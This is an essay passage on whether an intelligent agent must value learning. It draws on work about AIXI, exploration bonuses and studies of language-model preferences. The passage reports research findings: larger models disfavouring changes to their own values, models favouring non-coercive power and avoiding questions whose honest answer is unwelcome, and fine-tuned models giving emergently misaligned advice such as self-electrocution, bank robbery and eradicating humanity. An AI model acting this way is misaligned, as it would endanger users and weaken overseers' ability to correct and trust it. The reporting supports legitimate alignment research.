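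The policy can be anything a computer could carry out, such as sitting still. With one setting of the construction, AIXI is about 99% confident that moving would send it to this hell, so moving is worth less than 0.01 to it on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore sits still as long as it expects sitting still to earn more than 0.01. Nothing it perceives while sitting still will lower that confidence, because a world with a hell looks exactly like a world without one until it moves.

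Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Nobody would choose such a language on purpose, but Leike and Hutter know of no agreed way to pick a natural one. For a system that only predicts, a bad choice of language causes a bounded number of wrong predictions before the data correct it. But an agent that acts must gather much of its data itself, and if it believes the data aren't worth gathering, it never finds out that it was wrong.

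This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on AIXI to refute the growth claim, because it shows that an agent can infer perfectly and still learn very little. But the problem comes from the agent's initial beliefs, not from its desire for reward. With different initial beliefs, the same desire would have led it to act.

### A standard that AIXI fails

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for whether an agent eventually learns to act well. Both compare the reward the agent can expect from its current position with the reward it could expect from there if it knew exactly how its world worked. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two shrinks to zero in every world in some large class, such as all the worlds a computer could simulate. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its life shrinks to zero,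 which allows it to keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weak standard. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal, as can any agent that starts from a fixed set of initial probabilities and only maximises expected reward. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They find this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances learning against gaining reward in a principled way.

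The standard is hard for any agent to meet. Lattimore and Hutter describe a world where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. To do well there, an agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second world looks the same at first, but gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent has chosen "down" for long enough. An agent that has learned to do well in the first world will never get that reward in the second. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no agent whose choices are fully determined by its past can meet the strong standard, at least if it discounts the future in any ordinary way.

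The proof need not apply to an agent that chooses partly at random. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, it will explore about 14 times in the first million steps, and the number of explorations will grow without limit while the loss from exploring shrinks towards zero. Random exploration still isn't enough, because some discoveries require a long series of actions in the right order, and some opportunities are so rare that a random explorer will keep missing them.

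### Agents that want to know

An agent that valued learning for its own sake would seem to avoid the problem. Laurent Orseau, who proved the result about AIXI, also designed such agents, which he called knowledge-seeking. They receive no external reward, and their utility depends only on what they perceive or learn. Of the agents that computer scientists have defined exactly, they are perhaps the closest to Land's intelligence that is "a value for itself".

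*AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a set of demonstration programs, describes three of them. Two seek out percepts they thought improbable. In a world without chance this works, because a surprise always shows that some hypothesis was wrong. In a world with chance it can fail badly, since a rich enough source of random noise will stop these agents from exploring anything else. The third agent maximises information gain, which measures how much its beliefs change:

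information gain = Σ over worlds: P(world | new evidence) × log [ P(world | new evidence) / P(world) ]

A surprising observation is not always informative. Each toss of a fair coin surprises an observer by one bit, but if she already knows the coin is fair, she learns nothing about how the world works. Opening a box that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball also surprises her by one bit, and this time she learns something. An agent that wants information will therefore open the box and move on, whereas one that wants surprise will toss the coin forever.

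A pure knowledge seeker is an odd ideal of intelligence, though. It might learn how to cure a disease and then never cure anyone. It can also run out of things to want. If it begins with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about its world, it has only about 10 bits to learn. Even with infinitely many hypotheses, the amount it can learn is limited if its total uncertainty is finite. Once it has learned nearly everything it can, further learning brings it almost no reward.

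Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, combined the two kinds of agent. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, usually takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward, as AIXI does. At each step, however, it may instead follow an "expedition", the plan of a certain length that it expects to be most informative. The chance that it takes the next step of an expedition of m steps is

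the smaller of 1 / (m² × (m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain)

where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive it is. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1, and it makes long expeditions rare. Inq takes any given step of a two-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/12, and since it decides afresh each time, it completes both steps with a probability of at most 1/144. The second term makes exploration fade away as there is less to learn.

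Inq meets the strong standard in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that it doesn't become more and more far-sighted as it ages. The proof works because a Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour correctly. AIXI may never pull the right lever, so its predictions about that lever can stay wrong forever. Inq always has some probability of making each informative expedition, so it eventually predicts the results of all of them correctly and can choose the best course of action.

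This is the strongest formal support for the growth claim. Inq sometimes gives up expected reward for information, so if we judge what an agent values by what it will sacrifice, Inq values learning for its own sake. Its designers say people do the same when they stop to investigate something without seeing how it will help them. Inq's guarantee, which AIXI lacks, depends on this extra exploration.

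Another agent weakens the case because it explores without any preference for information. A Thompson sampling agent picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, then picks again. In the example with the levers, an agent that thinks there is a 1 in 103 chance that the right lever will ever pay would occasionally draw a world where that lever already pays, and would pull it. As Cohen and colleagues explain, the true world never loses all its probability, so the agent will keep drawing it and become very familiar with the best way to act there. Thompson sampling meets the weak standard but not the strong one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names it as a way to repair AIXI. The agent learns because of how it chooses its actions, even though its utility doesn't refer to learning.

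### Why exploring everything is dangerous

The drawback of such guarantees is that the agent eventually tries everything. In the 2020 paper with the lever example, Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either bring about any given event or lose the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will be destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated". They compare incapacitation to a psychiatric hospital taking away patients' pens. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

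The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to secure nearly perfect reward forever. Suppose the agent has jumped off a ledge ten times and gained nothing. In one of the worlds a computer could simulate, the eleventh jump leads to perfect reward forever. If the agent never jumped again, it would not be optimal in that world, so an agent that is optimal in every world has to keep jumping. If each jump has even a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is below 1%, and that chance approaches zero as the jumps continue.

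One of the three remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he didn't jump. They think this makes AIXI's decision to stop exploring look reasonable.

Thompson sampling leads to the same end as Inq's inquisitiveness, so the danger isn't specific to a love of learning. It comes from demanding success in every possible world. AIXI's failure therefore gives Land little support, because the growth claim is about becoming highly intelligent, which is a much lower standard. A child who refuses to test whether she can fly can still become a physicist, and no scientist has tried everything infinitely often.

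An agent can also acquire most knowledge without taking risks itself. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which maximises reward but leaves all exploring to a mentor, who could be human. Mentee asks the mentor to take over more often when it expects to learn more from it. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking, although it may miss things the mentor never tries.

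### Montezuma's Revenge and the noisy television

Engineers met the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game released for Atari computers in the 1980s. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple full of traps. To score the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a ledge, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key, and almost any slip is fatal. A reinforcement learner that starts by pressing buttons at random practically never reaches the key, so it gets no reward to learn from. Early systems that played many other Atari games well scored little or nothing on this one.

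In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind gave an agent extra reward for seeing unfamiliar screens. They couldn't simply count how often each screen had appeared, because exactly the same picture rarely comes up twice. Instead they trained a program to predict screens and measured how much one more sighting of a screen raised the probability the program assigned to it. A rise from 1% to 2% means the program had effectively seen such a screen about once before, while a rise from 1% to only 1.01% means it had seen one about 99 times. The bonus is one divided by the square root of this "pseudo-count", so it shrinks as the screen becomes familiar. The agent reached far more of the temple's rooms with the bonus than without it.

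In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI measured novelty differently. They trained one neural network to predict the output of another, whose weights were random and fixed. The prediction error is larger for new screens than for familiar ones, so it can serve as a bonus. Their agent did better at Montezuma's Revenge than the average human player, without seeing anyone else play.

These bonuses reward signs of learning, which an agent can produce without learning. For example, an agent that earns reward for prediction errors may stop in a maze to watch a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Orseau's surprise seekers have the same problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such an agent from working out which world it is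 in.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows why a cleverer agent wouldn't see through the trick. It describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once at some unknown time or may never ring. The agent must first choose between two permanent modes. In one, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but its display then goes dark. In the other, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, and the agent never gets that answer. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so it learns nothing by watching.

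Viteri and colleagues worked out which mode is best for each kind of reward. A count-based bonus of Bellemare's type favours the display if the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more. Rewards for surprise also favour the display, as does empowerment, a reward for being able to influence future observations, because the agent can affect the digits. Information gain favours the answer about the alarm, as long as the agent discounts the future. These results are for agents that maximise their reward perfectly, so more intelligence would only make agents with any of the first three rewards choose the display more reliably.

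Even a reward for changes in belief can make an agent prefer to learn less. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent that is unsure of four yes-or-no facts, so it considers 16 worlds equally likely. It can learn all four facts at once, or it can learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose its reward is the total amount by which its probabilities move. Learning all four at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers fifteen others from 1/16 to 0, for a reward of 1.875. Learning a single fact halves the number of possible worlds, which always moves the probabilities by a total of 1, so learning three facts one at a time gives a reward of 3, and the agent prefers that option. If the reward were information gain, the agent would prefer to learn all four facts in this case, since that gains 4 bits and learning three gains only 3.

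Anyone who builds a mind to value intelligence has to specify exactly what it should value, and several natural attempts produce a mind that prefers to watch coloured digits instead. Land writes as if an intelligence could value intelligence without such a specification.

### What AlphaZero did without

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, is the clearest practical counterexample to the growth claim. It started with the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, played millions of games against itself, and became better than any human player at all three. Its only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It received no reward for playing an original opening or improving its understanding of a position.

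AlphaZero did explore. When it considered its next move, its search gave extra weight to moves it had examined less often, and during training DeepMind added random noise to its choices. But this affected only which moves it examined, and didn't make it rate unfamiliar positions as better. Like a Thompson sampling agent, AlphaZero tried new things because of how it made choices, not because its utility rewarded them.

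Chess suits this kind of learning much better than Montezuma's Revenge. Every game ends with a result, so even two players moving at random soon produce something to learn from. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always challenging but never hopelessly better. Losing a game did it no harm, and the position on the board contained almost everything it needed to know. In Montezuma's Revenge, a beginner gets the same score for nearly reaching the key as for standing still, and a bonus for novelty supplies the feedback that chess provides without one.

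Land could object that AlphaZero is highly skilled but not highly intelligent, since it can only play board games. That is fair, because the growth claim is about general ability, and board games are a narrow domain with clear rules. He could also point out that AlphaZero didn't set up its own training. DeepMind's researchers, who were certainly curious, decided that it should play against itself and for how long. Perhaps any mind that learns without valuing learning needs someone else to value it.

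The second objection is good, but it changes the growth claim. A schoolboy who studies only because his parents make him is still learning, and he may become highly intelligent even though only his parents valued learning. Land requires intelligence to be "a value for itself", and an intelligence that grows because other people want it to doesn't meet that requirement.

### Bonuses for language models

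Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which deal with far more subjects than a board game. The model writes a solution to a problem and is rewarded if the final answer is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, explains that exploration is difficult here because the intermediate steps earn no reward and one early mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. A very hard mathematical problem therefore resembles Montezuma's Revenge, and several groups have tried similar remedies.

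*CDE* (2025) gives a model a "curiosity" bonus for responses to which it assigned a low probability. The bonus is the average of −log P over the words or parts of words in the response. If the model gave each of them a probability of 0.9, the bonus is about 0.1, and if it gave each a probability of 0.5, the bonus is about 0.7. Without a limit, this would encourage strange and inaccurate writing, so *CDE* caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. Where a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, the cap is also 0, so only correct answers can receive the bonus.

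Other groups measure novelty differently. *ExTra* (2026) compares the meaning of whole lines of reasoning by turning them into lists of numbers and calculating the angle between them. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's own internal activity, which avoids training extra networks like those Burda's method requires. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead reduces the reward of an agent acting over many turns when its latest observation adds nothing to what it has already seen, such as when it repeats itself or gives an invalid command.

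*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests that such bonuses aren't always necessary. It compared two agents that learned to answer questions by retrieving paragraphs of text. Both earned 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise, but one could earn an extra 0.1 if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had found. Training expanded what both agents could do, but the agent without the bonus gained more.

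The comparison isn't quite fair, since a hardware conflict ended the second agent's training at step 700 of a planned 1,000. The suggested explanation is still plausible. Even before this training, the model tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per problem, so a reward for variety had little to add. The beginner in the temple can only press buttons at random, whereas a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing starts with many sensible things to try, because the people who wrote it had already done much of the exploring.

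### From a training bonus to a final value

Even when a bonus is necessary, the trained agent may not want what the bonus rewarded. AIXI and Inq are defined by formulas that specify what they pursue, but a neural network has no such formula. Training uses the reward to adjust the network so that behaviour that received more reward becomes more likely. Several different tendencies may have led to the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which of them the network ends up with.

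Suppose engineers train a robot in thousands of mazes. It earns 10 points for reaching the exit and 1 point for each new room it enters, and the exit is always somewhere it hasn't been yet. The robot learns to head for unopened doors. It may want to enter new rooms for their own sake, or it may want to get out and have learned that exits lie behind unopened doors. Its behavior in training would look much the same either way.

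The engineers could find out more by switching off the bonus and putting the robot in a maze where it can see the exit from the start. If it leaves at once, exploring was probably only a means to an end. If it opens every door first, it may have come to value exploring for its own sake, or it may just have a habit that no longer serves any purpose. They could then penalize the detour, for example by having it drain the robot's battery, and train the robot a little longer to see how easily it gives up the habit.

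A novelty bonus is less likely to produce a lasting taste for novelty than it may seem. A count-based bonus shrinks as rooms become familiar, so late in training most of the reward the robot can still gain comes from the exit. Engineers can also reduce the bonus to zero before training ends.

Conversely, a robot that never received a bonus might come to love exploring because exploring so often led to the exit. This is what Land means when he says that nature makes final values out of overgrown instrumental ones, and it may well be how babies came to be curious. A mind can acquire a love of learning this way, but the growth claim is that a highly intelligent mind must have one, and AlphaZero became the best chess player in the world without any reward for learning.

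## Language models: what they can do and what they prefer

AlphaZero can only play board games, so it can't show whether a mind could become broadly intelligent without valuing learning. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a better test because they can write software, explain physics and draft contracts. Researchers have also begun to measure these models' choices and have found ways to change them.

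### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model starts as a neural network with random settings. Developers feed it an enormous amount of text, and at each point it gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Following a proof makes its last line easier to predict, so the network picks up methods of reasoning as well as facts. In a second stage, developers use sample conversations and reinforcement learning to turn this predictor into an assistant. They reward it for solving mathematical problems, writing programs that pass their tests, and giving answers that people or other models judge to be helpful and harmless.

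The first stage of training rewards accurate prediction, and the second rewards correct solutions and good conduct. Neither has to reward a model for valuing intelligence. Some developers add bonuses for novelty, but these are optional.

The results are still impressive. For *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Sam Wang, Sofiia Lobanova and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies and listed each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The scores range from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers could give all 20 models tasks from 44 occupations, which AlphaZero could not have read.

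Such breadth is compatible with the growth claim, because a model, like the robot in the mazes, may have come to love learning even if nobody rewarded it for that. It might also only sound as if it loves learning. Much of its training text comes from people who love their subjects, and a network that can predict what an enthusiastic physicist would write can also write like one.

It therefore helps to distinguish stated preferences, choice behaviour and final values. A man may state a preference for salad over chips to his doctor, then choose chips in the canteen. Neither shows whether he wants chips for the taste or because they are cheap, and only wanting them for the taste would make eating chips something like a final value for him. Most research on language models measures stated preferences, some measures choices, and final values are much harder to measure.

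### Whether preferences become more consistent

In the best-known study of stated preferences, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and asked each model which it would prefer, requiring it to answer with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two options.

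They fitted a utility model to the answers. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose less poverty has an average utility one unit above the kayak's and each variance is 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose less poverty 84% of the time. If the gap were two units, it would be 98%. Should a single set of numbers predict the answers to questions that played no part in the fitting, the preferences are fairly coherent.

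A utility function fitted the preferences of more capable models better. Those preferences also contained fewer cycles, the circular preferences that break the transitivity axiom. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

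A small model can become more consistent without coming to prefer different things, so greater consistency is little evidence for or against the revision claim. Two other results are more relevant. One is that larger models' utilities resembled each other more than smaller models' did, as one might expect if intelligence led minds towards the same values. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happens because developers train large models on much of the same text. Comparing models of different sizes is also a little like comparing ethicists with other professors, because neither follows a single mind as it thinks more.

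For the second result, the researchers added outcomes in which a model would later come to prefer what it now ranked lower. The larger the model, the more it tended to dislike the reversals that went most strongly against its current preferences. This looks like Gandhi refusing the pill that would make him want to kill, as Bostrom's goal-content integrity would predict, whereas Land expects intelligent minds to hold their original goals more loosely. However, the models only chose between lettered options, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

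They also looked at something close to an Omohundro drive, scoring outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and comparing these scores with the models' utilities. Most models moderately favoured non-coercive power, but larger models did not favour it more. More capable models tended to be more averse to coercive power. One would expect the opposite trend if greater intelligence by itself made minds adopt the drives as their real purposes, though the trend may also reflect developers training models to disapprove of coercion.

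### How stable the answers are

A one-letter answer may depend on how the question is presented. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in long software logs. The two models they checked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, produced much the same rankings despite these changes.

The order of the options mattered more. When a model had no clear preference, it sometimes chose the same letter even when the outcomes were swapped. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the model must pick one option. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other answers better. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means the consistency comes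 partly from the averaging. A user who asks once, in one order, will not always get the answer the utilities predict.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) likewise treat the numbers behind a one-word choice as a utility scale. They found that models whose choices depend on the position of the options also tend to be sensitive to which other options are offered. They describe what they measure as the preference a model has before it reasons, and leave open whether it would survive deliberation, which is the crucial question for the revision claim.

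Sam Wang and colleagues made the choices more consequential by requiring each model to do the task it picked. On questions from the website Quora, more capable models again had fewer cycles, and the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. When the researchers left out the six models that most strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60, and a rank-based correlation was no longer statistically significant. On occupational tasks, the trend nearly disappeared after similar filtering. The researchers prefer the unfiltered figures because a model that always picks the first option is incoherent whatever the reason. But whether weak models have confused values or just a habit of picking the same position matters to the question of whether intelligence brings more definite wants.

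A model may also rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but using the preferred outcomes as incentives produced no reliable improvement in the models' work. A person might likewise rank countries consistently without working harder to benefit the top one.

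### Longer reasoning and random mistakes

An agent with settled goals should at least fail in a consistent way when its goals differ from its maker's. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but all of it is variance. If a third model alternates between 10 and 14, its average is 12, so bias² and variance are both 4. The researchers call the share that comes from variance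 "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. (For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared version gave similar results.)

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be partly because hard questions need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but still more incoherent.

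The larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to go there reliably.

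These findings conflict less with those of *Utility Engineering* than they may appear to. An agent can have a clear goal and still make different errors each time it pursues it. One-letter questions can reveal the goal, while the variance in the errors shows how consistently the agent pursues it. Averaging several answers divides the variance by their number without changing the bias. If the third model in the example averaged four answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. But as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent acting in the world often can't undo its earlier attempts.

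Most of the tasks have correct answers, so inconsistent results are usually weak evidence of what a model prefers. A set of open-ended safety questions comes closest to testing values. The answers varied more on questions that models reasoned about for longer, and Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about its own disconnection. Reasoning may have made its preference less stable, or it may never have had one and longer reasoning produced more ways of saying so. Either way, the answers did not converge, whereas Land's argument requires thinking to lead minds towards valuing intelligence.

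These models are also hard to use as a test of the revision claim, because a chain of reasoning normally leaves the network's weights unchanged. When Ana came to love mathematics, she still loved it the next morning, but a language model could reason its way to a new value in one conversation and show no trace of it in the next, unless someone saved the argument or trained the model on it.

### Changing conduct while ability stays about the same

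Developers can make lasting changes through fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. If weak orthogonality is true, this could give a model different aims without making it stupid. Mazeika and colleagues tried a mild change of this kind with Llama 3.1 8B. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using other language models to play people with profiles from the US census, and fine-tuned Llama to share its preferences. On questions it had not seen in training, Llama's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training also kept the network's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been, and the researchers report that this preserved its ability to predict text.

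Jan Betley and colleagues caused a more dramatic change by accident when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) write in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley's group called this "emergent misalignment".

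At OpenAI, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it beyond programming in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Copies of GPT-4o trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad advice about cars gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

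Other groups have since measured how often this happens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0 to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

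Such percentages depend heavily on the marker, which is usually another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, marked the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and it gave misaligned responses 5.9% of the time. A low rate may therefore reflect the marking or the effect of any unusual training. Gupta and colleagues add that many studies don't check well enough whether a model has simply become worse at everything.

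Domingues and colleagues did check. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and scored the results for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using only questions outside the field of training. For each behaviour, they expressed the change as a share of the largest possible increase. If 20% of a model's answers were bad before training and 44% afterwards, the rate has risen by 24 points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.3. They also tested scientific knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. The averages across all 13 datasets were:

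| Model | Increase in bad behaviour (1 = largest possible) | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
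| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral changed the most, but it also lost nearly seven points of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B is more informative because it lost less than two points, yet its behaviour became much worse, and ignorance can't easily explain why it expressed more hostility to humanity. Copies trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, so what the models learned to say caused the change, not the extra training itself.

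The last column weakens the conclusion somewhat, because every model whose conduct changed a lot also gave more confused or rambling answers. Domingues and colleagues left these answers out when they scored behaviour, but a model that rambles more often has arguably lost some intelligence, even if it can still do arithmetic. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give different figures. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because their fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual network.

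Even so, the experiments are decent evidence for weak orthogonality at these models' level of ability. Two copies of a network can be about equally good at science questions but differ sharply in whether they act as if they wish people well. However, this is evidence about conduct, and a model can play a villain without having a villain's final values. The models had also acquired their abilities before anyone changed their conduct, so the experiments, like Yudkowsky's story about the alien, don't settle the growth claim.

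### Values that come in bundles

Emergent misalignment is also evidence against picturing a language model as Taylor's ideal optimiser. An engineer could change the utility that such an optimiser assigns to reliable cars without changing its other utilities. But when OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o to give bad advice about cars, the model also recommended bank robbery. Its attitudes to cars and to crime were evidently not stored as separate entries that someone could edit one at a time.

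Miles Wang and colleagues looked for the connection inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. Of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment, including one that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

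A plausible explanation is that a network learns from human writing which traits tend to go together. People who knowingly sell dangerous code are often unkind in other ways, at least in stories. Training a model to write such code without comment may then strengthen its representation of that kind of character, including the character's other behavior. Researchers still disagree about the cause, as Domingues and colleagues note, and some attribute the effect to the training process itself.

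If this explanation is right, a model's values are tied more closely to each other than to its abilities. That would explain why Miles Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. On this account, the examples brought back a whole character, so the model didn't need to relearn kindness one subject at a time.

This result gives Land some support. Learning to write insecure code seems like a change in skill, but it also changed the model's behavior in matters unrelated to code. That fits Taylor's remark that, in practice, learning a great deal will change a person's values. But the revision claim is about a thinker whose own thinking changes what it wants, and here researchers caused the change by choosing the examples. The misaligned models also didn't become more devoted to intelligence. Their new behavior depended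 on the training material, since correct code and sound advice didn't have this effect.

### Whether any model loves learning

Models prefer some kinds of work to others. In one experiment, Sam Wang and colleagues had each of the 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then do the version it chose. The models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The comparison controlled for the length of the work, so a preference for writing less doesn't alone explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

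The researchers also had models choose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all the models most preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection they produce when free to write anything. Requests to explain a concept came next, while requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations ranked low across all 20 models. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

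A model can like explaining concepts without loving learning, just as a teacher can enjoy explaining gravity for the hundredth time without learning anything about it. What the models did in their free time is perhaps better evidence of a love of learning. The researchers gave each model 20 sessions in which it could do whatever it liked with a computer and web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read news about astronomy. More capable models used more tools and covered more topics in a session.

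We would probably call a student curious if she spent a free afternoon reading about astronomy. Similar behaviour in a language model has other possible explanations. It may be imitating how a thoughtful assistant in a story would spend free time, or it may have learned in training that using its tools tends to earn reward. It also gave up nothing by reading the news, since the session offered no other way to gain anything. Sam Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are hard to explain by what developers reward. But they couldn't compare the models with versions that had only learned to predict text, so the preferences may come from human writing, in which people seldom ask for tedious tasks such as alphabetising a list.

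Some developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Sam Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report the models' choices between tasks that differ in harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. A model that chose difficult tasks might enjoy a challenge, or it might expect them to be more useful to people. None of these dimensions is learning or self-improvement. The case studies in *Utility Engineering* cover politics, the value of different lives, patience, power, the spread of similar AIs and changes to a model's own values, but they don't isolate intelligence either.

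This work doesn't show whether any model values intelligence for its own sake, because none of the studies ran the right test. That test would resemble the offer to the two paperclip makers, in which only the curious one gave up paperclips for a fact it couldn't use. Researchers could give a model a task that earns points and let it give up some of them to learn something irrelevant to the task. They would have to vary the wording and the subject, and make clear to the model that nobody would praise it for its curiosity. Such a test is feasible, since Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck have already built games in which a model must weigh points against a penalty such as being shut down.

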